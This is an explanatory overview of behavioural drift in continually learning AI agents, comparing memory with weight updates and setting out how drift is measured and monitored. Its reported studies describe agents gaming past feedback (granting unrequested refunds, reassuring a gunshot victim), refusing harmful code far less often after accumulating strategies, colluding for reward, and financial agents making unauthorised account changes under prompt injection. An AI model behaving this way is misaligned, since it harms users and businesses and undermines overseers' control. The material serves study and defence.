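# Tracking Behavioural Drift in Continually Trained AI Agents: Memory versus Weights

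## How an agent changes through its memory and its weights

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools, instructions and usually a memory. It might search some files, run a program and use the result to choose its next action. Some agents keep changing after release because they collect notes on past work, and in some cases their developers also retrain the model on data from its use. Such an agent may handle the same request differently in June than it did in January. Researchers call a lasting change of this kind behavioural drift. Tracing it to a cause requires some knowledge of the agent's parts and how each one changes.

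The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine how it responds to any input. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, describes each weight as fixing how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to a fact or a rule. Memory is information that the system stores outside the weights and retrieves into the model's input. Instructions are the standing text that an operator puts in front of every request, such as a rule that the agent must never issue a refund without approval. Both reach the model as text in its input, but instructions seldom change, while memory grows with use and the system retrieves only the entries that seem to fit the task. Tools are the programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a database.

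### One correction, two routes

Suppose an agent prepares invoices for a small firm and writes 3 April as 04/03. The bookkeeper tells it that the firm puts the day first.

If the correction goes into memory, the system saves a short note, such as "dates: day before month", with the customer's name attached. A week later the bookkeeper asks for another invoice. A retrieval step compares the new request with the stored notes, finds this one and adds it to the input. The model's weights haven't changed, but it now writes 03/04. If the retrieval step misses the note, the model repeats the old mistake.

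If the correction goes into the weights, the developer's system saves the exchange as a training example. A training procedure calculates a small change to each weight that would make the corrected invoice more probable, then applies those changes, normally together with changes from many other examples. The model now tends to put the day first even with nothing about dates in its input, and the rule isn't written down anywhere. The tendency may also spread to cases the bookkeeper didn't have in mind, such as an invoice for an American customer. To compare the model before and after, someone must have saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one moment in training.

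A little notation makes the difference exact. Write xₜ for the input at step t, θₜ for the weights and mₜ for the memory. The agent's action yₜ is a random draw from a distribution that depends on all three:

yₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, θₜ, mₜ)

Let eₜ stand for experience, meaning the record of a task and any feedback on it. Two rules then carry the agent to its next step, in a form adapted from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work for agents:

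θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, mₜ, eₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ, mₜ, eₜ)

The bookkeeper's note is an update through G, and the retraining is an update through F. When the weights are frozen, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ and only the memory changes.

Each update rule depends on both the memory m and the weights θ. In many systems the model writes its own notes, so changing θ changes what it writes to m. The memory also affects θ, because the training data come from sessions in which the memory was already influencing the model. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, trained their model on its own attempts together with the retained context that had shaped them. After a few rounds of such training, a habit that began as a note can end up partly in the weights.

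An agent's instructions and tools can change too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into model parameters, memory, tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. The equations above let only the weights and memory change. When instructions or tools also change, we add them as a third term, hₜ, and the full state is (θₜ, mₜ, hₜ).

Researchers use "continual learning" for changes either inside or outside a model's weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) sorts methods by whether they update the model's parameters or something outside them, and *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) defines a version that leaves the model unchanged. Saying that an agent "learns continually" therefore does not specify what changes. "Continual training" is narrower and means repeatedly updating a deployed model's weights, often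 with data from its own use.

### How the routes compare

| | Note in memory | Update to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect on the next task | Waits for a training run |
| Scope | Usually one user or one team | Everyone who uses the same weights |
| Readability | Usually plain text | Numbers with no individual meaning |
| Deletion | Remove the entry | No reliable way to remove one lesson |
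| Reversal | Restore an earlier copy of the store | Load an earlier checkpoint and lose all later training |

Memory changes faster than weights mostly because it costs less to update. Retraining a large model after every session is prohibitively expensive, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), and training on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode general abilities. But Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that retained experience takes up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and that the system has to process that text each time. Lessons stored in the weights don't use any of the context window.

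The greatest risk of changing the weights is how many people the change can affect. A provider normally serves many customers from one set of weights, so the bookkeeper's correction could change how the agent behaves for strangers. A malicious correction could spread the same way, and Transformer notes that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of user feedback. However, a developer can confine a weight change to one customer, and a change to memory can also spread if a team of agents shares it.

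The surveys strongly favour memory over weights for readability and deletion. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, find the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs in stores outside the model, and the weakest support for auditing and deletion in memory held inside it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. These judgements are not based on deletion tests, and they somewhat overstate memory's advantage, because by the time someone deletes a note, the system may have used it in a summary, a reusable procedure or a training example. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair this derived material.

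### Adapters and consolidated memory

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer likens it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says one takes up about as much storage as a short phone video. An adapter is like a memory in that an operator can load it for one customer and leave it out for the next, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But its contents are as unreadable as any other weights, and an operator cannot remove the rule about dates and keep everything else the adapter has learned. In the notation above, θ covers the main weights and any loaded adapter.

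Developers can also move memory into the weights deliberately. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that extracts reusable knowledge from sessions with users, then trains that knowledge into the model's weights. If a developer did this with the invoice note, deleting the note afterwards would not remove the habit.

A mechanism's name is not a reliable guide to whether it changes an agent's memory or its weights. Google's Titans architecture, for example, has a "neural long-term memory module" that updates its own weights while the model runs and the core model stays frozen, which is a change in weights under the definitions used here. Han and colleagues use "parametric memory" for everything from temporary caches, which vanish with the session, to permanent edits of the parameters.

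### Which deployed systems retrain on use

Most retraining happens on a schedule. A developer trains a model, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and releases it. Months later, the developer trains a successor, perhaps using feedback from users, and repeats the process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an alternative, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, its weights differ from the ones the evaluators tested, even though the developer hasn't released a new version.

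Real systems fall between these two pictures. Cursor, for instance, trains its coding model on user interactions and aims to produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Each checkpoint is discrete, as in scheduled retraining, but the data come from live use and five hours is too short for the months-long cycle of testing and release. Cursor's process is therefore continual training in the sense used here.

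The leading general models have mostly run on weights that stay frozen between releases, and this still appears to be true in late 2026. In October, Chen and colleagues described deployed language models as largely static. In January, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of frontier model and agent software, all with frozen weights and with notes and skills carried from task to task, but this set-up was chosen for the test and doesn't show what providers do elsewhere. All of this evidence is indirect, and the Oxford group notes that outsiders learn little about how often providers update their models.

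Retraining on use is further along in narrower products, and among companies that adapt a model for their own purposes:

- The start-up Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their work applications, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically on the results. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, names Harvey, Rogo and Decagon among its customers and reports that Harvey and Rogo train models on contract analysis and company valuation.
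- Microsoft's Foundry platform offers reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a customer's own data, and each improvement becomes the baseline for the next, as Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports. How many customers run this loop, and how often, is unclear.
- In research, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a service that updates a deployed agent's weights from its accumulated experience.
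- Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, study small models that adapt to one person on a laptop. There the main worry is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training.

### Does an agent need to learn in its weights?

According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a deployed system rarely applies a user's correction beyond the incident that prompted it, and is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Everyone in this dispute starts from roughly this complaint, but they disagree about whether fixing it requires changing the weights.

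The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks learning on the job requires changing a model's weights, but his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* begins with a fair account of the opposing view. A new employee may need six months to become productive. If a context window could hold those six months, the model could learn the job from its input, with no change to its weights. Context windows have grown quickly, so on this view developers could wait for longer ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and expects that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, according to *Transformer*.

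Patel answers that a store that grows with every lesson from every user does not scale. He also argues that people compress what they learn, and that compression helps them generalise. Finally, he argues that the most valuable information about how a model fails appears only in deployment and is not currently used to update the weights. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agrees that the gap is a major bottleneck. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that continual learning may prove easier than it looks, but this does not settle whether it is needed.

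In the most direct test so far, memory improved an agent's performance more than weight updates did, though weight updates also helped modestly. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a suite of everyday personal apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the agent's first attempts at each task, before it could learn from that task. For memory, they simply replayed earlier attempts in the agent's input. For weight updates, they trained an adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes better-than-average attempts more likely. Mean success was 28.8% with no adaptation, 37.0% with weight updates alone, 49.4% with the best memory policy alone and 51.6% with both.

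That last gain of 2.2 points is uncertain, since the two scores have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. But under a memory policy that also kept failed attempts, adding GRPO gained 6.3 points and helped in all 20 comparisons. The type of training also mattered, since self-distillation used alone left the agent slightly worse than no adaptation. In the study's traces, agents repairing database queries with memory alone increasingly submitted an answer without running an exploratory query first, and they went back to checking when GRPO was added. This may be what the useful weight updates contributed. Perhaps memory supplies the facts of a workplace and the weights supply working habits, though one study of one small model is weak evidence for that.

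Other experiments give mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight update methods on a model of similar size and concluded that prompt-based methods fall short in most settings. One of these methods, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of it after a round of biology. This is only limited evidence against memory, because a searchable store can keep its finance notes when biology notes are added. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory reached 2.6 times the success rate of the same kind of agent with a fixed document collection, and solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed.

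Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, doubt that the question has a single answer. An assistant should remember a user's preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week and still have the abilities its operators validated last month, and they argue that weight changes should not handle all of these. That seems right for the invoice dates, where a note takes fewer resources and is easier to withdraw. Their argument does not settle Patel's case, a job that takes months to learn. On the longest task sequence, of 44 tasks, in the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates alone did about as well as memory alone.

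## What counts as behavioural drift and how it is measured

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in an agent's distribution of actions on the same tasks. An agent picks its actions partly at random, so one changed answer is weak evidence of drift, and an operator needs to check whether the probabilities have changed. Suppose a shop runs an agent that must refuse any refund the manager hasn't approved. In January it refuses 99 of every 100 unapproved requests, and in June it refuses 97. Most customers wouldn't notice, but the agent now pays out wrongly three times as often.

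The agent's reference state is the recorded combination of weights, memory, instructions and tools that serves as the point of comparison. For a task x, let pᵣ(y | x) be the probability that the agent takes action y in its reference state, and let pₜ(y | x) be the same probability at a later time t. The amount of drift is then

Dₜ = average over tasks x of d( pₜ(· | x), pᵣ(· | x) )

where d is any distance that equals zero when the two distributions match. An operator sets a tolerance ε and treats the change as drift if Dₜ exceeds ε and still does so on later tests.

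*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition. They score each reply for some behaviour, such as toxicity, and test whether the distribution of scores differs from a baseline model's by more than ε. But they pool the scores across prompts, so opposite changes can cancel out. If the shop's agent became stricter about shoes and more lenient about coats by the same amount, its pooled refusal rate would not change.

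### Changes that look like drift

An agent's score can vary between attempts even when the agent hasn't changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. One configuration solved 28.8% of the tasks on its worst attempt and 32.4% on its best. Across all 12, the gap between best and worst ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (which controls random sampling) to zero didn't help, because rounding and the batching of requests still produce small differences. These often appear within the first few percent of a run and then lead the agent to a different solution.

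A change in users' requests can also resemble drift. Suppose the shop's agent refuses 99% of requests for unapproved refunds and 2% of other requests. If requests for unapproved refunds fall from 10% of the total to 5%, the agent's overall refusal rate drops from 11.7% to about 6.9%, although it treats each kind of request as before. Testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks removes this problem.

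An agent's results can also change because the world has changed. If a supplier redesigns its website, an agent that used to complete orders there may start to fail. The simplest check is to rerun the reference version on the current website. If it fails too, the redesign is the likely cause. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists several other places where a shift can begin, including the retrieval system, the tools and the policy on refusals.

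No statistical test can distinguish drift from an authorised improvement, because both change the distribution of the agent's behaviour. The team therefore needs a written record of which behaviour it meant to change and by how much. Abbas and colleagues make the same point about their drift statistic, saying that a nonzero value only identifies requests for someone to inspect.

### Setting up the comparison

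The operator fixes the reference state by saving a checkpoint of the weights, a copy of the memory, the instructions, the tool versions and the settings. The settings can greatly affect how much drift is measured. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was about 1 point below the reference, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points below the reference.

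Kaplan compared the model trained on harmful advice with the same model trained on correct advice, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Comparing it with the original model would have mixed that effect with the effect of the harmful advice. For a deployed agent, the natural comparison is usually with the last state that someone assessed and approved.

The tasks should cover the behaviours the operator cares about, including rare ones. Abbas and colleagues recommend a permanent set of tasks for comparison over time and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. With continual training, the operator also has to keep the permanent set out of the training data, or the agent may improve only on the test.

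Repeated runs help only to the extent that they are independent. For each of two traits, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had a model paraphrase each one six ways. He counts 30 independent units, not 180, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) likewise counts a whole run of interacting agents as one unit, because the agents share a history. Even when an agent works alone, its trials may not be independent if it has a memory, since notes from the first trial can affect the second. The tester should therefore restore the saved memory before every trial.

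Comparing a version with itself gives a baseline for comparing two versions. Kaplan did this for 40 model set-ups and found that two samples from the same set-up typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

### Choosing a measure

The refusal rate is the simplest measure of drift. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, labels each checkpoint with its drop in mean refusal rate from a fixed baseline. This measure is easy to interpret, but it doesn't capture anything an agent does after it agrees to help.

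Abbas and colleagues instead count the share of requests on which two consecutive versions reach a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person:

Dₜ,ₜ₊₁ = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x. If an agent's choices vary randomly between runs, this number is above zero even when nothing has changed. If the shop's agent has a 1% chance of error on every request, two runs of the same version disagree about 2% of the time. After the fall to 97%, the old and new versions disagree about 3.9% of the time, so the operator should look at the excess over 2%.

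Tool choice is often more revealing for agents, because they act mainly through tools. A common measure of change in tool choice is half the sum of the absolute differences between each tool's share of calls before and after. If an agent moves from 70% database queries and 30% web searches to an even split, the result is 0.2. This measure ignores the order of the calls, which can be compared separately, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

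Text distance converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It doesn't require a set of expected outcomes, so it can detect changes nobody thought to look for. But it also picks up harmless changes of style, and it can rate two sentences as similar when they differ only by the word "not".

A judge, usually another language model, can score qualities that are hard to count. Kaplan found that his judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge. He also warns against relying on a single overall score. In a preliminary run across seven traits, the overall score did not change even though acceptable answers on self-interest fell by roughly 18 points.

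The judge can drift as well, particularly if it is a hosted model that its provider updates without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a set of anchor items with fixed human labels, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the agent can't affect these items, so a widening gap between the judge's labels and the human labels must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified the judge as the source of drift in all 60 runs with a silent version change, and in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter scoring prompt had contaminated the main monitor.

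### How many trials a small change needs

Suppose the shop wants to detect the fall in refusals from 99% to 97%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (the test's power). The number of independent trials for each version is approximately

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.97, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 765 trials per version. Detecting a fall to 98% would take about 2,300. If the shop tests its reference version so heavily that it knows the old rate almost exactly, it needs only about 570 trials of each new version to detect the fall to 97%.

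Small tests therefore detect much less than they appear to. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more. With 100 trials per version, the shop would catch its 2-point fall less than one time in five, and would usually find "no significant difference". *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, deals with this by allowing three verdicts. A version fails if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a minimum the tester chose. It passes if the drop is not significant and the test had enough power to find one. Any other result is inconclusive. When a test finds no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change it could have missed.

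### Testing a stream of checkpoints

The calculation above is for one comparison. Cursor's target of a new checkpoint every five hours would mean about 1,750 checkpoints a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who tested each one would get about 88 false alarms a year even if the agent never drifted, and more if they tracked several behaviours. Staff would probably stop investigating the alarms after a few months.

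To expect only one false alarm a year, the operator would have to tighten the significance threshold to roughly 0.06%. This raises the number of trials needed per version from 765 to about 1,800, or more than three million agent runs a year for a single behaviour.

Checking the results as they arrive makes the problem worse, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck, and an ordinary significance test allows for only one. Li simulated a common industry practice of repeating such a test on a rolling window whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

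Sequential tests allow constant checking. One family works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Say the shop knows its reference version wrongly pays out on 1% of trials, and it bets a starting stake of 1 that the rate is now 3%. Each wrong payout multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The shop raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the true rate is still 1%, the factors average exactly 1, so the shop can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. After 100 trials, the stake would be about 0.4 with one wrong payout and about 35 with five. If the rate really has risen to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 250 trials on average, though an unlucky run takes far longer.

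Richter and colleagues use a more flexible version in which a small neural network learns how to bet, with a discount for the tolerance ε. They removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared the checkpoints with the originals. Even for the checkpoints closest to the originals, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials of up to 2,000 samples, with a false alarm rate below 5%. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect.

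This guarantee can delay detection in a long deployment. The stake shrinks while nothing is wrong, so when a change comes late, the stake has to regain what it lost before it can trigger an alarm. Restarting the stake at every checkpoint avoids the delay but brings back a separate 5% risk of a false alarm at each one.

### Slow drift and the choice of reference

Suppose a model's refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by 0.05 percentage points with each checkpoint. After 40 checkpoints, it is 97%. At one checkpoint every five hours, this takes just over eight days.

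A test against the previous version will almost certainly miss a step this small. With 765 trials per version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points, ten times the size of the step. The operator would see about two alarms in 40 comparisons, the same as with no drift at all. Detecting a single step reliably would take more than 600,000 trials per version. However, the fortieth checkpoint differs from the original version by the full 2 points, and a test with 765 trials per version has an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

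A fixed reference doesn't suit every behaviour, because a learning agent is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows in simulation that a fixed reference flags legitimate learning, while a reference that moves with recent behaviour comes to include a lasting change. The best compromise is probably to use a different reference for each behaviour. The shop's rule on unapproved refunds should never loosen, so the shop can keep the January reference for it indefinitely. Its tone towards customers may change for good reasons, so the shop can adopt a new reference for tone whenever someone approves the change. It should also keep the old one, because a series of small approved changes can add up to one that nobody would have approved at once.

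### An audit of financial agents

Even a well-designed test can miss drift if it averages over the wrong thing. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) gives the clearest example so far. Li and Zhu let agents learn from ordinary tasks in a simulated bank, then measured how both their competence and their security had changed. The model's version stayed fixed, so only the text the agents had learned could differ.

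The attack was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as the description of a payment. The agents had no defence against it. Li and Zhu tested three learning methods: SkillOpt, which edits a written skill document; ReasoningBank, which stores lessons and retrieves the relevant ones; and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable procedures. They repeated the learning process three times from the start, each time giving all three methods the same 22 practice records. The final tests came from 15 task families, with 135 ordinary cases and about 405 attacked cases for each method.

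| | Before learning | SkillOpt | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 74.1% | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Agent read the hidden instructions (exposure) | 82.0% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Attack succeeded once the agent had read them | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Attack succeeded, all attacked cases | 49.6% | 53.0% | 47.4% |
| Unauthorised change to the account | 58.3% | 68.5% | 59.5% |

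SkillOpt clearly improved accuracy, but it also raised overall attack success by 3.4 points, an increase that might be too small to trigger an alarm. Overall attack success is the rate at which the agent encounters hidden instructions multiplied by the rate at which attacks succeed after it does. SkillOpt increased the first rate and reduced the second. It had taught the agent to check past transactions and files before acting, which probably helped with ordinary work but also exposed the agent to more hidden instructions. Unauthorised changes to the account rose by 10.2 points, three times as much as attack success, because an agent can send money to the wrong place without achieving the attacker's particular goal.

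The accuracy figure also hides some losses. SkillOpt fixed 23 cases that the agent had got wrong and broke 10 that it had got right. Some of those 10 are probably noise, since repeated runs of the original agent differed in 10 of 135 comparisons.

Agent Workflow Memory lowered accuracy to 31.9% and attack success to 19.5%, but these drops reflected a formatting problem rather than a less capable, safer agent. The saved procedures contained formatting from another system, and in 380 of 540 runs the agent copied it, writing out its actions as text without calling any tools. When Li and Zhu removed the formatting tags and kept everything else, accuracy returned to 75.6% and attack success rose to 57.5%.

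These results show that the averages can mislead, but they don't establish how often this happens. The audit covers one main model in one simulated bank after a single round of learning, so it can't show drift building up over time. Li and Zhu ran three repetitions and don't claim statistical significance. SkillOpt increased exposure and unauthorised changes in all three, though unauthorised changes rose by only 0.7 points in one. Attack success rose in two and fell in one.

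### The "Agent Drift" simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a January paper on systems of several cooperating agents, reports much larger figures. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. These are projections from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled systems built on GPT-4 and two Claude models. The results depend on his assumptions about how agents degrade, although parts of the paper read as though he had observed real deployments for up to 18 months. The small p-values he reports apply only to differences between the simulated groups and are not evidence that real agents behave the same way.

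His measure, the Agent Stability Index, is a weighted average of 12 quantities, including the similarity of answers, the choice of tools, agreement between agents and how often a person has to intervene. The reference is an agent's first 20 interactions. Tracking several behaviours together is reasonable, but a single index can hide a change in one of them, as Kaplan's overall score did. The threshold also varies. Rath's definition of drift uses an index below 0.75, his figure of 73 interactions uses 0.85, and his classification of drift types uses 0.70.

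Rath's finding that people intervene about three times as often in drifting systems is also partly circular, because the rate of intervention is one of the 12 quantities used to decide whether a system counts as drifting. The simulation is best read as a list of things to monitor, and it can't show how common drift is, how fast it develops or what causes it. It assumes the weights never change, so its figures don't apply to continually trained agents.

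## Evidence that memory changes behaviour, and how it is detected

Researchers have measured behavioural drift in real models when the memory changed but the weights stayed fixed. They created the conditions specifically for these experiments, and some of the changes in behaviour were large.

### How stored experience shifts behaviour

Suppose the system behind the shop's refund agent saves only conversations that ended with a high rating. Customers tend to rate refunds highly, so the memory fills up with refunds and leaves out the refusals that followed the manager's rule. The saved records may then give a false picture of the job even if each one is accurate.

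Summaries can lose conditions, as when "The manager approved a refund for a damaged coat" becomes "give refunds for damaged goods", without the manager's approval. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the term semantic drift for facts that degrade through repeated summarising. Each summary starts from the last one, so a lost condition doesn't return unless the system has kept the original record.

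Retrieval adds its own errors because a note can resemble a request without being relevant to it. For example, a request to "quickly check" a payment might retrieve a note that a customer wants quick replies.

Finally, models repeat actions that received good feedback before. If a generous refund once earned a five-star rating, the agent may offer one to a customer who only asked about a delivery. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this deployment-time reward hacking, where the agent follows a shortcut that was associated with good feedback in the past but harms the user or the business.

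The breadth of a lesson seems to matter a great deal. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a free-form lesson after each task, then tested the lesson on other tasks. Many lessons helped with similar tasks and hurt performance on tasks that looked similar but needed different behaviour. Broad lessons with few conditions did the most harm, including on tasks the agent had previously solved.

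### Refusals, refunds and a gunshot wound

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. Over three rounds of ordinary software repairs, the agent condensed its attempts into written strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, both without memory and with the strategies in its input. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor completed the attack.

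Nobody had planted anything harmful in those strategies. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of simply adding text about coding. A third condition with neutral text of the same length could have done so. When Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss, and attack success fell to 13.1%.

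In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. They gave the cases to seven leading models, and both a model and a person judged the answers. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had earned good feedback before, and the agent offered the same to a user who had been shot. In customer service, an agent offered refunds that nobody had requested.

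In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action that had succeeded in the past. Without these histories in memory, no model did so. This is strong evidence that the histories caused the behaviour, but we can't infer much from it about how often real histories would do the same, because the researchers wrote these to contain a tempting shortcut. Reminding the models that memories are only for reference reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

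To see how such a shortcut might arise, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, whereas the models they retrained got worse gradually. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. That is a plausible cause, and it would be easy to test by deleting that record and rerunning the requests. Because each test had only ten requests, a single request moves the score by ten points, so the timing of the drop is more convincing than its exact size.

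### Personal preferences in professional tool calls

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, included the neutral control that the coding experiment lacked. They ran each task with no memory, with neutral memories about the user's personal life, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched those showing a trait in length, format and level of detail. In one scenario, a user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose a "quick" validation mode before merging a large product catalogue, although the task needed a "comprehensive" one.

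The measure counts critical settings in a tool call. If P* is the set of critical settings and D is the subset that moves from its no-memory value to a worse one, the degradation rate is

r = |D| / |P*|

and the drift due to the biased content is r(biased) − r(neutral). Dabas and colleagues tested eight models on 105 scenarios, with five trials per condition. Neutral memories degraded 5 to 12% of the critical settings and biased memories degraded 38 to 83%. The drift persisted when three widely used memory systems decided what to store and retrieve. Those systems often removed the personal context, so a remark about novels reached the model as a general instruction to be quick.

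These are worst-case figures. Dabas and colleagues used one model to write the scenarios and revised them over up to four attempts to produce the most drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings, which made the error easier to make. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the drift remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 with settings that seemed vulnerable, such as whether a code repository is private or public. The same adversarial procedure produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. An operator could use a scan like this to decide which tool calls to check first.

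### What the context carried and what the weights carried

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that abandon their training as they learn from experience. All the weight training took place before the experiments began. During the experiments, only the history of decisions and rewards in the agent's input changed from round to round, so the weights did not change, although the paper's description could easily be read that way.

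Han and colleagues let models solve problems either with a coding tool, for a deduction of 0.7 points, or by direct reasoning, for a deduction of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one. The models were given easy problems over successive rounds and then tested on hard ones. Two versions of Qwen had been trained beforehand to use the tool, one with GRPO and one with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

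| | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The three Qwen models started at different levels because of their earlier training, and each then used the tool less because of its accumulated history. Clearing the history would return each model to its starting state. Han and colleagues conclude that training gives limited protection. Here the protection did not last, since both trained versions ended slightly less accurate than the untrained one. But accuracy changed unevenly between rounds, so the small differences at the end may be noise.

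In another experiment, eight agents who could all see each other's past choices could collude for a higher reward, but only if enough of them joined in. When collusion needed two or four participants, early successes encouraged more of it, even among models trained to avoid it. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged it, and the collusion rate often fell close to zero by the third round. A shared history can therefore make agents more or less likely to follow the rules, depending on what earned a reward.

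Training held up better in a bargaining game. Each agent had to push a shared value up or down for six rounds, and a DPO-trained model kept its violations consistently low while the untrained model's violations rose. Training's protection seems to depend on the task, and the paper's general claim that alignment is fragile is stronger than its results support.

### Tracing a change to one memory

Comparing an agent with and without its whole memory shows that memory affects its behaviour, but an operator usually needs to know which entry to fix. For example, if the shop's agent has begun to pay refunds that the manager hasn't approved, the operator needs to find the entry that led it to do so.

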